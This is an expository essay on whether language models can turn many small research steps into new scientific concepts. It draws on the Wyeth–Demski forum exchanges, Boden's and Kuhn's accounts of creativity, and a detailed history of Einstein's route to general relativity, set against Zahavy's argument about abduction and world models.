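# Can Many Small Steps Produce a New Scientific Idea, and What Do Language Models Lack for It?

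## The argument that small steps add up, and how it can fail

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to find new results. Since the 1960s, researchers have built programs that search for formulas, molecules or mathematical concepts. Most of the interest is now in large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and can therefore write proofs, code and hypotheses. These models make at least a little progress on many research problems, and users can run them as often as their budget allows. Some people conclude that, with enough repetition, the small gains will add up to any possible discovery. Others reply that the great discoveries depended on new concepts, that small gains don't add up to a new concept, and that language models lack something they would need to form one.

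### Small steps and new concepts

A small step, or incremental progress, is a gain made with the concepts, measures and methods already in use. For example, an astronomer takes a small step by using Newton's laws to calculate the orbit of a newly found comet. The result is new, but it doesn't change the concept of an orbit.

A conceptual insight is a new concept, or a new way of posing a problem, that makes other results reachable or explains why they hold. Darwin's theory of natural selection is a standard example because it explained fossils, the work of animal breeders and the odd distribution of island species by one mechanism, when they had been separate subjects. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, offers a workable test, which is whether a listener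 who has had the idea explained in words can say "I get it now" and build further insights on it. A calculation can be useful and give the right numbers but still fail this test if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding.

A representation is the terms in which someone states a problem and describes its possible answers. For many centuries astronomers described a planet's motion using circles carried on other circles. Kepler changed the representation by replacing the circles with an ellipse and adding a rule for how the planet's speed varies along it. Circles can approximate this motion closely, and for Mars each further pair cuts the remaining error roughly tenfold, but an exact match would take infinitely many. Kepler's representation describes the same motion with one curve and one rule, and Newton could later ask what force would produce such a curve.

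The search space is the set of all candidate answers that a given representation and set of moves can produce. Suppose a chemist looks for a drug by fixing a molecular skeleton with six positions and trying ten side groups at each. The search space contains a million molecules, all with that skeleton, so the chemist cannot find a molecule with a different skeleton however many combinations of side groups they try.

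Historians and philosophers drew similar distinctions long before language models existed. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn separated normal science from revolutionary science. Normal science solves puzzles inside a paradigm, a body of shared achievements and standards that teaches a field which questions are worth asking and what an answer looks like. A revolution replaces the paradigm and changes the field's vocabulary. After Copernicus, for example, the word "planet" came to include the earth and no longer included the sun or the moon. But Kuhn argued that only precise normal science brings out the anomalies (results that persistently fail to fit) that put a paradigm in trouble. So even on the view most favourable to leaps, many small steps have to come first.

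In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later writings, the philosopher Margaret Boden sorted creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, as the chemist with the side groups did. Transformational creativity changes the rules, making possible thoughts that the old rules excluded. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring, at a time when chemists thought in terms of open chains. Doubts about language models usually concern this last kind. Christian Perone, who writes about machine learning, suspects that breaking the rules takes much more than drawing samples from a model. He finds evolutionary methods more promising, especially those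 that change the generator of hypotheses along with the hypotheses.

### What a language model does

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts all the weights very slightly to make the right token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the outputs that earned a reward more probable. The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without human judgement, such as a proof checker or a test program. After training,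 the weights normally stay fixed. A user supplies a context, which is the text the model works from, and the model extends it one token at a time, reading its own output as it goes. Reasoning models write out extensive intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Any intermediate results exist only in the context and are lost with it unless someone saves them or trains a model on them.

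### The exchange of early 2025

On 13 February 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth (2025) argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that human-level AI was probably decades away. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI research. Wyeth supposed that models interpolate, match patterns and to some extent discover underlying rules, rather than merely repeating their training text. Yet although they had memorised more than any human could, he wrote, they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He thought this would make no sense if intelligence were a single quantity that developers could increase. He concluded that it consists of several distinct functions and that models lack some of them. He suspected that they lack efficient learning from the context, continual learning from one session to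 the next, and coherent planning over long periods. He thought that both kinds of learning depend on an ability to restructure one's knowledge in detail.

He also gave an architectural reason. He argued that training rewards predicting the next token and the network spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it can hardly deliberate across many tokens. A commenter called hmys objected that the network keeps the intermediate results from its layers, and later positions in the text can read them. Training therefore rewards intermediate results at one word for being useful a hundred words later. Wyeth agreed that the objection removed "a fairly load-bearing part" of his model. Another commenter, williawa, replied that a limit remains. Information moves up one layer each time it passes to a later position, so a chain of internal computation can't have more stages than the network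 has layers, however long the text is. To continue beyond that limit, the model has to write out text and read it back.

That made the argument depend on written reasoning. Wyeth expected long written reasoning to disappoint. Turning a rich thought into discrete symbols, so that the next step can do without the rest of the thought, seemed to him a hard problem that nobody knew how to solve. Choosing what to write to serve a distant goal is also a different skill from predicting text. When a reader asked about models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, he replied that he expected the method to work in a narrow class of tasks that includes coding assistance but not autonomous discovery.

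Shortly afterwards, Wyeth and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, put the factual question to the forum in a post titled *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* Demski had heard at second hand of a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model gave a causal explanation of the problem and proposed a change to the setup. The change worked, and the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. Demski concluded only that the number of novel insights was above zero. He also suggested that a model that learns to predict scattered facts may build up a picture of the world containing conclusions that nobody wrote down. He cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, after which the model could identify the city as Paris. He noted that this was not a new discovery, since people already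 knew where Paris was.

The thread also showed that novel insight is hard to define. One reader complained that any example of it can be argued away. Wyeth answered that there is no hard line, that his standard is the production of conceptual knowledge, and that a proof of any open conjecture would count unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose. This test is more generous than it looks, because a mathematician can settle an open conjecture with known methods and a lot of persistence. That is impressive incremental progress, and a model could do the same without forming a new concept.

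Another participant in the discussion made the case for repetition. Many users of these models would have accepted its premise, that a model can solve a novel problem when a person has laid the groundwork and asked the right question. The remaining step is to get models to do both themselves. The participant argued that they will learn to, because solving a hard problem often requires first inventing and solving easier ones. The participant expected such a model to work for days on an interesting research problem and often produce something new.

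Wyeth took the argument to be that models can make progress of size epsilon (an arbitrarily small positive amount), so they can repeat it N times and make progress without bound. "But this is not the structure of conceptual insight as a general rule," he replied, and referred to the architectural reasons in his post. He had just given up part of those reasons, so his reply is weaker than it sounds. He denied that insight is a sum of small steps but didn't describe what structure it does have.

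The defender of repetition then restated the case in a way the epsilon summary does not quite capture. In this version, a model learns by reinforcement learning on open mathematical problems, and an automatic proof checker judges its attempts. The model fails at most of the problems until it learns to seek marginal progress by trying simpler cases or working on loosely related questions. Some of those side results will be new. By then the model can pose novel and fairly important problems unaided, and the defender expected this to scale to a researcher well beyond human ability. The repetition here happens during training and changes the model, which makes it more powerful than running a fixed model a thousand times. An objection can refute one version without refuting the other, but participants switch between the two in much of the later argument about iteration.

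One reply in the thread objected to the training version of the argument. If an ability would be useful, changing the weights toward it would earn more reward, but training can produce the ability only if some setting of the weights has it. Telepathy, for example, would be very useful to social animals, but evolution has not produced it. The objection is logically correct, and the defender had not argued that the ability was attainable, but this does not show that it is unattainable. Telepathy would need a physical channel that animals do not have, whereas posing a simpler version of a problem is an ordinary use of language, and the mathematical writing used to train models contains many examples of people doing it. Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly brings out those that a base model already has is an empirical question.

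Another participant asked where the reward for a concept would come from. A proof checker can verify a proof, but no similar tool can verify that category theory or Bayesian probability is a fruitful way to think. In the imagined training setup, a new concept would be rewarded only if it later helped solve problems on the list, possibly after a long delay. A concept that explained a great deal but helped solve none of those problems would get no reward.

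### Four ways in which repetition fails

If every step gains epsilon, N steps gain N times epsilon, which exceeds any limit once N is large enough. This conclusion holds only under four conditions, each of which can fail independently: the gains do not shrink, another gain is always available, earlier gains remain sound, and the path leads to the target.

Even if every step brings some progress, the total can be limited when the gains shrink. Suppose the first step brings a gain of 1, the next 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, each half as large as the one before. After ten steps the total is about 1.998, and it never exceeds 2, however many steps follow. Shrinking gains don't always impose a limit, because the speed of the shrinking matters. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number. The growth is slow, taking 12,367 steps to pass 10 and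 about 272 million to pass 20. A research program with returns like these would in principle reach any level, but in practice it would look stuck.

A search can also get stuck at a local maximum, a candidate that no single permitted small change improves, even though better ones exist. The chemist's molecule may be one. Perhaps swapping the side group at position two or position five alone weakens it, but swapping both makes it far stronger. A rule that accepts only improvements will never find the pair. The usual remedies are to accept some losses, keep a varied pool of candidates, or allow bigger jumps. All of them require more testing. From any one of the million molecules there are 54 single swaps, 1,215 double swaps and 14,580 triple swaps. The chemist could still test all of these. With a hundred positions instead of six, the number of possible molecules is 1 followed by a hundred zeros,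 and unguided wide jumps become hopeless.

Mistakes can also accumulate over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and every step relies on all the earlier ones, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being sound. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000. With a perfect checker after each step and a fresh attempt after each failure, a sound chain of 100 steps takes about 101 attempts on average. Even a checker that misses one mistake in ten raises the chance of a sound chain to about 90%. This is a large part of why people who believe in repetition favour mathematics and programming, where checkers exist. The calculation assumes that the checker tests the right thing, but each step can pass its check even if the whole line of work rests on a poor concept.

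The fourth failure has the clearest proof. Greek geometers asked how to construct, from a line of length 1, a line whose length is the cube root of 2, using only a compass and a ruler without marks. Each move draws a line or a circle, and new points arise where these cross. Finding a crossing point means solving an equation of the first or second degree. As a result, for any length the geometer can construct, the lowest-degree equation it satisfies with fractions as coefficients has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. For the cube root of 2, that equation is x³ = 2, which has degree 3. Since 3 is not a power of two, no number of steps can construct this length. The French mathematician Pierre Wantzel published a proof along these lines in 1837.

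Constructions with a ruler and compass can approximate the cube root of 2, about 1.25992, as closely as anyone likes. One gives 1.25, another gives 1.26, and a longer one gives 1.2599. A score that measured closeness would keep rising, even though no number of these steps can produce the exact value. The exact value can be constructed in a few steps if the geometer puts two marks on the ruler and is allowed one new move, sliding the ruler until the marks lie on two given lines while the edge passes through a given point. This move makes it possible to solve cubic equations.

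Marking a ruler is a simple act, but it was not on the list of allowed moves, and no sequence of those moves is equivalent to it. In a search over possible sets of tools, however, the marked ruler is one small step from the plain one. What Boden would class as a transformation in one space can be a few small steps in a larger space, so it matters a great deal which space a language model searches.

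### When the search space is everything one can write

A strong reply to the ruler-and-compass example is that those tools can construct only certain lengths, while language and computer programs can express any theory that a scientist has ever been able to write down. Demski remarked under Wyeth's post that reasoning models are in some sense Turing-complete, which means that they could carry out any computation with enough written steps. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov argued that long reasoning traces probably have enough capacity to support general intelligence, given the right weights. He called this a necessary condition, not a forecast. A model also gives every next token some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it could produce any theory that fits into its context.

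The reply refutes the claim that such a system cannot produce new theories, but the number of attempts needed can still be too large. Suppose that stating a new idea takes 20 successive choices, and that the model makes each one correctly half the time. About one attempt in a million gets all 20 right, and a machine can make that many attempts. If the idea runs against the patterns of the training text, so that each correct choice has a probability of one in ten, the model needs about 10²⁰ attempts, which is far too many to be practical. The same idea can therefore be within reach of a system that already works in suitable terms and out of reach for one that does not, although both can express it.

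Feedback on the parts changes these numbers more than anything else does. If someone confirms each choice as soon as it is right, the 20 choices take about 40 tries at even odds, or about 200 at odds of one in ten. The argument for small steps depends on discoveries being like this, with partial versions of an idea already useful. The argument against it is strongest when an idea is of no use until it is complete. Wyeth's sentence about the structure of insight makes good sense as a claim that insights are like that, although he did not put it in those terms. Whether the claim is true is then a factual question, and the answer may differ between discoveries.

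Feedback is also hard to get for most problems. *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, an online essay, compares the problem with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and picked up patterns and rules of thumb along the way. Go was the best case, according to the essay, because a computer can simulate the game. Most problems that people want to solve can't be simulated this way, which makes exploring an exponentially growing space far slower and more expensive. A biologist's partial idea may need months of laboratory work to show whether it was a step forward. The author expects the necessary advances to come eventually, but not within five years.

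### Human insight as generating and discarding

All of this assumes that people do something other than search, which a commenter in Demski's thread questioned. The commenter wrote that finding a novel insight in mathematics often involves much work that "resembles brute-force or evolutionary search". For example, a mathematician might ask how a result generalises and think up five half-formed answers. Four turn out to be trivial or wrong. The fifth also fails, but the attempt turns up a curious object or trick, and the mathematician drops the original problem to pursue it.

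The last move is still trial and rejection, but the target has changed along the way, so being stuck on the first question no longer matters. This move also requires the ability to notice that a by-product of a failure is worth keeping, which generating ideas does not supply. Others in the discussion made the related point that a generator of random words would eventually produce an insight, but nobody would call the generator insightful. They wanted to know whether a model can produce genuine insights and recognise them by itself, at least at the rate of human scientists.

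The commenter's example was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, to which language models had contributed an interesting conjecture and a clearer proof of it than the authors' own. The models had also written many plainly wrong proofs, and the human authors had picked out the good one. On this evidence the models were better at producing ideas than at judging them, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. The commenter thought both parties deserved credit for the insight, and argued that people who credit only the humans until a model can do the whole job alone will see a sudden jump where the work shifted gradually. Wyeth said the example shifted his view slightly, but objected that the humans had apparently proved the results first and that the results might not have been new.

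The comment supports the other side less than its author may have hoped. Human insight may be search, but that doesn't mean any search will do. People have a sense of which five generalisations to try and which accident to follow up, and they go through very few candidates. Still, the comment removes one easy argument against machines, since generating and discarding a great many bad ideas cannot by itself disqualify a system from discovery.

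### Wyeth's revision

In late 2025, Wyeth wrote that his view from February was already not holding up very well. He thought he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, and had been too sceptical that the techniques used for text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning. But he added that language models had still not produced any very convincing original insights, and that his earlier view might turn out to be more right than his later one.

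Early in 2026, Wyeth lost a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The bet concerned a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Wyeth had bet that the measure would level off before it reached eight hours, but METR's first score for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, according to the newsletter issue *AI #157: Burn the Boats*. Wyeth conceded and called the predictions in his post "probably wrong". He now thought very short timelines more likely than not, but he maintained that some of his narrower expectations had held up, including that developers would find it hard to make models reason in internal signals instead of words.

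The bet was about whether models could complete long tasks, mostly software tasks with definite solutions. A model can complete a very long task of this kind using only concepts that people gave it, so losing the bet was strong evidence against Wyeth's forecast but only weak evidence against his claim about conceptual insight. His remark that convincing insights were still missing bears more directly on that claim, but he made it before models produced their mathematical results in 2026.

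## General relativity, 1907 to 1915: a leap or a chain of steps?

Einstein's general theory of relativity is a useful test of Wyeth's claim that insight is not a sum of small steps. It replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, so it is a conceptual insight and a representation change on any definition. Historians can follow the work closely because a notebook of Einstein's private calculations from the decisive months survives. Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, used this discovery in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap behind it. For the history, he follows *Einstein for Everyone*, an online textbook by the historian of physics John Norton. Norton's research supports part of Zahavy's argument and counts against much of the rest.

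### The thought of 1907

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity removed absolute simultaneity from physics. Two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time, and both can be right. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on how the other branches of physics fitted this theory. Most fitted with modest adjustments, but gravity did not. In Newton's theory, the sun's pull on the earth at any moment depends on where the sun is at that same moment, and in special relativity observers don't all agree on which moments at the two places are the same.

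Physicists could repair this by letting gravity's pull travel at the speed of light, so that a movement of the sun would affect the earth about eight minutes later. Norton writes that many versions of this repair would work, and that all of them changed Newton's predictions very little. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, two of the leading mathematicians of the time, saw no serious difficulty beyond having too many good solutions to choose from.

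Einstein worked out how bodies would fall in such theories. In the simplest case, a body moving sideways at speed v accelerates downwards at g(1 − v²/c²), where g is the normal acceleration and c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, this reduces the acceleration by one part in a trillion, which is far too small to measure. Other physicists knew about the effect and disregarded it, but Einstein thought it ruled these theories out because it contradicted Galileo's rule that all bodies fall at the same rate. He concluded that no adequate theory of gravity would fit inside special relativity.

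While working on this problem, he had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. This was already well known in Newtonian physics. It follows from the equality of inertial mass, which measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity acts on it. Newton's theory does not explain this equality, and Einstein decided that it could not be an accident. He imagined a physicist who wakes up in a closed box, far from any star, while something pulls the box with a steady acceleration. When the physicist lets go of objects, the box leaves them behind, so from inside they all appear to fall at the same rate. In his principle of equivalence, Einstein asserted that the field in the box is a real gravitational field, and that this holds for every physical process, including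 those involving light and clocks.

The defect in the existing theories came out of a calculation, but the principle changed the concept of gravity. Einstein now counted the apparent force in an accelerating box as gravity, although physicists had regarded it as a side effect of the motion. The principle also gave him one gravitational field in which all bodies were certain to fall alike, and he could study it with mathematics he already had. Over the next five years he calculated what happens in the box and extended the results to other fields. He found that clocks run slower lower down, so a clock on the sun should run slower than one on earth, and that light bends downwards, so starlight that grazes the sun should bend too. In 1911 he realised that astronomers could check the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse.

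### A repair in 1912

By early 1912 Einstein had a full theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. In this theory the speed of light c varies from place to place and takes the place of the gravitational potential, the quantity from which Newtonian physicists calculate the pull at each point. In the accelerating box, c = c₀ + ax, which grows steadily with the height x. Newton's equation for the potential φ is Δφ = 4πGρ, where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of matter. The operator Δ compares a quantity at one point with its average nearby and gives zero for anything that changes at a steady rate. Einstein wrote down the obvious counterpart, Δc = kcσ, where k is a constant and σ is the density of matter.

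He submitted this on 26 February 1912 and found before the paper was in print that it could not be right. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, reconstructs what went wrong. Suppose that several masses sit on a rigid, weightless frame, all at rest. Under Einstein's equation, the forces that the masses exert on one another do not cancel, so the frame would start to move by itself. Einstein first tried to save the equation by changing other parts of the theory. He considered giving gravitational mass to the stresses in the frame, but that would have broken the equality of the two kinds of mass. He then tried multiplying momentum and force by powers of c, which did not work either. On 23 March he submitted a corrected equation:

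Δc = k(cσ + |∇c|²/2kc)

Here ∇c measures how steeply c changes from place to place. The new term removes the unbalanced force. It also turned out to equal the energy of the gravitational field, so gravity had become a source of gravity. This idea, which Einstein introduced to correct a mechanical absurdity, survives in the finished theory.

The correction conflicted with the principle of equivalence. In the empty box, σ and Δc are both zero, but c changes with height, so the new term is not zero and the two sides of the equation are no longer equal. Einstein had to restrict the principle to infinitely small fields. Norton separates the vivid principles that Einstein later celebrated from the working rules that theorists learn in daily practice, such as the conservation of energy and momentum. When the two conflicted in 1912, Einstein kept the conservation rule and gave up part of the principle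 of equivalence.

### Curved geometry and the near miss

Another thought experiment led Einstein towards geometry. Measuring a disk ten feet across with one-foot rulers takes ten rulers for the diameter and about 31 for the circumference. If the disk spins, then according to special relativity the rulers along the rim shorten but those along the diameter do not. When the rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, each ruler on it shrinks to 0.8 feet, so the circumference takes about 39. Euclid's geometry therefore fails on the spinning disk. Since Einstein already linked acceleration with gravity, he expected gravity to involve non-Euclidean geometry too.

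The disk argument is again a calculation within special relativity, but the conclusion Einstein drew from it in 1912 changed the concepts a second time. The gravitational potential had been one number at each point. He replaced it with ten numbers that fix distances and times around that point, and he now described a falling body as following the straightest available path. He did not know the mathematics for this. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found in the library a 1901 review article by Ricci and Levi-Civita, whose methods let physicists write equations in any system of coordinates.

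The two men then came very close to the final theory. Grossmann took the standard measure of curvature, the Riemann tensor, and condensed it into an expression that is almost the one in the modern equations. The theory had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady, and Grossmann declared that this expression did not. The causes are still debated, but Norton thinks one assumption played a large part. Einstein was sure that space around the sun is exactly flat and that curvature appears only when time is included. He had carried this assumption over from his theory of static fields, where it seemed too minor to question, but in the correct theory space near the sun is curved too. On this account, the right candidate failed because the test contained a mistake, and an automatic verifier built on the same assumption would also have rejected it.

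Einstein fell back on physical clues. He turned his 1912 repair into a general method that used the conservation of energy and momentum to determine the form of the equations. This gave him ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning and held only in special coordinate systems. He and Grossmann published them in 1913 in a paper that historians call the "Entwurf", German for "sketch". The principle of equivalence now failed completely, though Einstein did not clearly acknowledge this. He even argued that equations of the kind he had abandoned were physically inadmissible.

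An observation could have exposed the mistake sooner. The Entwurf theory predicted half as much bending of starlight as the final theory does. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him.

By the autumn of 1915 Einstein himself had found three faults in his theory. It did not account for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, it did not extend the relativity of motion to rotation, and his proof that its equations were the only possible ones failed. He went back to equations that hold in all coordinate systems and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The first, on 4 November, contained errors, which he tried to correct on 11 November. On 18 November he showed that the new theory explained Mercury's orbit, and from the same calculation he learned that space near the sun is not flat.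 On 25 November he added the last term, which completed the equations. Throughout, he was correcting errors within concepts he had held since 1912.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain a surprising result. According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, so if discovery needed only these two, enough computing power should let them invent general relativity.

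He first argues that induction could not have produced the theory. Many AI researchers think of discovery as data compression, a view he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. On this view, a learner makes a discovery when it finds a shorter description of its observations, as Kepler did with his ellipse. But Newton's theory already fitted the observations almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Experimenters had confirmed the equality of the two kinds of mass to about one part in a billion, and astronomers blamed Mercury's anomaly on an unseen planet, Vulcan. The measurement of starlight that made the new theory famous came only in 1919.

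Zahavy adds that deduction could not have supplied the starting points either, because it only draws consequences from axioms it is given. The theory therefore needed abduction. He thinks Einstein performed it by imagining a physical experience, the feeling of falling or of standing in an accelerating box, and recognising it as the same as the experience of gravity. The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls this kind of thinking by doing manipulative abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a news report on the paper, illustrates ordinary abduction with a doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease. Language models can do this, but they supposedly cannot invent a cause for which no words exist yet, because they handle the language of physics without access to the things it describes.

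Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, a system that learns to simulate physical surroundings. He thinks a program that only generates video would not be enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training data. He prefers systems such as DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent can act and see what follows. Such an agent could cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens inside.

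He also concedes that a model might detect the conflict between Newton's gravity and the physics of light, much as software flags a bug. He thinks it could plausibly derive the final equations if given the assumptions available in 1915, and that it might find the mistaken assumption about static fields by dropping assumptions one at a time. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need some other kind of simulation. The paper contains no experiment, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it as a position paper.

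### Was there really no error signal?

Norton largely agrees with Zahavy about prediction error. He thinks that special relativity was implicit in nineteenth-century results on electricity and magnetism, and that Einstein found it by working out their consequences. General relativity began without a comparable body of new data.

However, prediction error is only one kind of signal. Einstein found others without any new measurement, by checking whether his theories agreed with each other and with the conservation laws. These checks revealed the conflict between Newton's "now" and special relativity, and the frame that would have moved by itself. A program can do such checks. Data also mattered by 1915, when Mercury's orbit counted against the Entwurf theory and then in favour of its replacement, so Zahavy's premise fits 1907 much better than it fits the last two years.

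The difficulty in 1907 was choosing among the repairs. Poincaré and Minkowski knew of the conflict and were content with a delayed force. Einstein chose differently because he insisted that all bodies fall at exactly the same rate, even though no instrument could have detected a small enough deviation. A model could try this systematically by taking each established rule in turn and working out what follows if it holds exactly. Equal fall would be high on any list of such rules, but so would the flatness of space, which is false. Nothing available in 1907 showed which rule to treat as exact, and Einstein himself misjudged several.

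The evidence on compression is mixed as well. Einstein shortened the theory when he merged inertia with gravity, because he no longer had to state separately that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy anticipates this point and replies that simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards. Curved geometry made the theory more complicated before it made it simpler, and a system that seeks the shortest description might prefer to add the hypothetical planet Vulcan. That would have been a sensible small step, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846.

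Simplicity was already a usable guide in 1913, when Grossmann's pages contained the simpler expression and Einstein gave it up for ten equations that nobody could interpret. Norton (2000) recounts in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* that Einstein came to believe he had lost three years, and nearly lost priority, by neglecting mathematical simplicity. But the simplest equation of February 1912 proved wrong within a month. A preference for short theories would probably have helped after 1912, but it could not have replaced the checks.

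### Where the axioms came from

Axioms cannot be deduced within the theory that rests on them, so this premise is true by definition. A theorist can still reach them without a leap, by analogy, borrowing or repair. Zahavy calls it a deduction to propose a field theory of gravity modeled on electromagnetism, but it is an analogy, because nothing in Newton's or Maxwell's equations implies such a theory. If language models can draw analogies like this one, less of the path to general relativity has to be explained by a leap.

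Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein had assembled by 1913, most of which have quite ordinary origins. Agreement with Newton in weak fields and an equation of the same general form as Newton's both came from the old theory. The mathematical object that describes matter and energy came from the physicist Max von Laue. In Norton's reconstruction, the principle that gravity is a source of gravity appeared when Einstein repaired his equation in 1912. The principle that falling bodies follow the straightest path began when Einstein was correcting the proofs of the second 1912 paper and noticed that his equations of motion followed from one compact rule. A year later, he and Grossmann presented this as the rule for straightest paths in a curved spacetime.

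That leaves two principles, the extension of relativity to accelerated motion and the principle of equivalence. The extension guided Einstein for years, but Norton reports a growing consensus that the finished theory does not achieve it in any interesting sense. The principle of equivalence is therefore the best candidate for a leap on the list, along with the decision to describe gravity by curved geometry.

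There was a second route even to curved geometry. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström built a theory of gravity within special relativity. When Einstein changed the quantity that acts as the source of gravity in that theory, the result described a curved spacetime. Its equation was R = κT, in which a single number for curvature is proportional to a single number for matter. This theory is wrong, since it predicts no bending of starlight. Einstein also knew the mathematics of curvature by then, so the second route was not independent of the first. Still, a physicist could get to curved spacetime by amending a conservative theory, which makes it harder to believe that only a leap could reach it.

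### Does insight need imagined experience?

Zahavy's claim about physical imagination relies heavily on Einstein's own recollections, which Norton warns leave out nearly all the complications and false steps. When Einstein first stated the equivalence principle in 1907, he compared two reference systems and treated them as equivalent for the practical reason that he could calculate in the accelerated one. Until 1912 he worked mainly with algebra and rarely if ever drew diagrams of spacetime.

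The common experience of falling also covers only a small part of the principle. The important claim was that light and clocks behave in the accelerating box as they do under gravity, and nobody can feel that. In a box three metres wide that accelerates at the rate bodies fall on earth, a ray of light drops by less than the width of a proton as it crosses. A simulation that learned from ordinary scenes would contain no trace of this effect. If its designers built in special relativity, an agent could observe the effect, but it would still have to decide that the field in the box is gravity. Zahavy himself warns that trained models often fit their data without capturing the underlying structure, and this could happen to a world model too.

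These objections do not refute one part of his claim, that Einstein's physical sense narrowed the range of axioms worth considering. Simulated experience may be one way to give a model such a sense.

Michael Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues against the thesis that scientific abduction always requires continuous bodily interaction with the world. He proposes that a change of representation, such as a good diagram, can serve the same purpose if it makes a hidden structure easy to see. His central case is a narrow kind of abduction, in which someone proposes that two separately developed structures are the same object and states exactly which part corresponds to which. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026), which reports a laboratory test of the leap, cites Farmer's paper as a challenge to Zahavy's mechanism.

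His evidence is one episode from 10 July 2026. The language model Claude Fable 5 was given a figure of a mathematical model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. It was told to search the web for similar-looking images and to examine their sources for possible improvements. Claude noticed that the figure used short line segments without arrowheads, a convention that astronomers use to map how intervening matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. It then proposed that the central operation in the memory model is equivalent to the one those astronomers use to turn distortions into maps of mass. Apart from a constant factor, both operations multiply a pattern on the sphere by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. Both therefore give zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, and lose the same information.

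Farmer acknowledges that this establishes little. A person supplied the search strategy, the checks were done in the same workflow as the proposal, and no independent group has repeated them. He does not claim that the correspondence is new. He proposes a benchmark of thirty figures but has no results from it, and he does not expect his method to explain mechanisms or produce causal hypotheses.

The thesis he attacks is also stronger than Zahavy needs, because Zahavy's remedy is a software simulation, which has no body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a position much closer to that remedy. They argue that intelligence needs grounding, which a body provides, but that an agent in a digital environment could have it without one.

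Farmer's suggestion that progress comes from representations fits some of Einstein's work. On one page of his notebook, Einstein derives the path of a mass that moves freely but cannot leave a curved surface. The mass follows the shortest path in the surface, a result that closely resembles the law of free fall in the final theory, and the derivation uses no imagined sensation. However, the match that Claude Fable 5 proposed is purely mathematical and leaves the physical concepts of both fields unchanged, whereas Einstein's principle changed what counts as gravity and led to new predictions about light and clocks.

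### Which capacities are essential?

*Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, a philosophy paper by Duede and Friedman, raises a more general objection, though it does not discuss Zahavy. It examines three capacities that philosophers say discoverers need and AI systems lack: competence in the field, awareness of one's own strengths and limits, and broad knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman argue that human discoverers commonly have these capacities but that discovery does not require them. Their main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the first pulsar in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed an irregular trace on a chart recorder and kept collecting data, although she could not yet explain it. On their account, a discoverer is someone who succeeds in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge.

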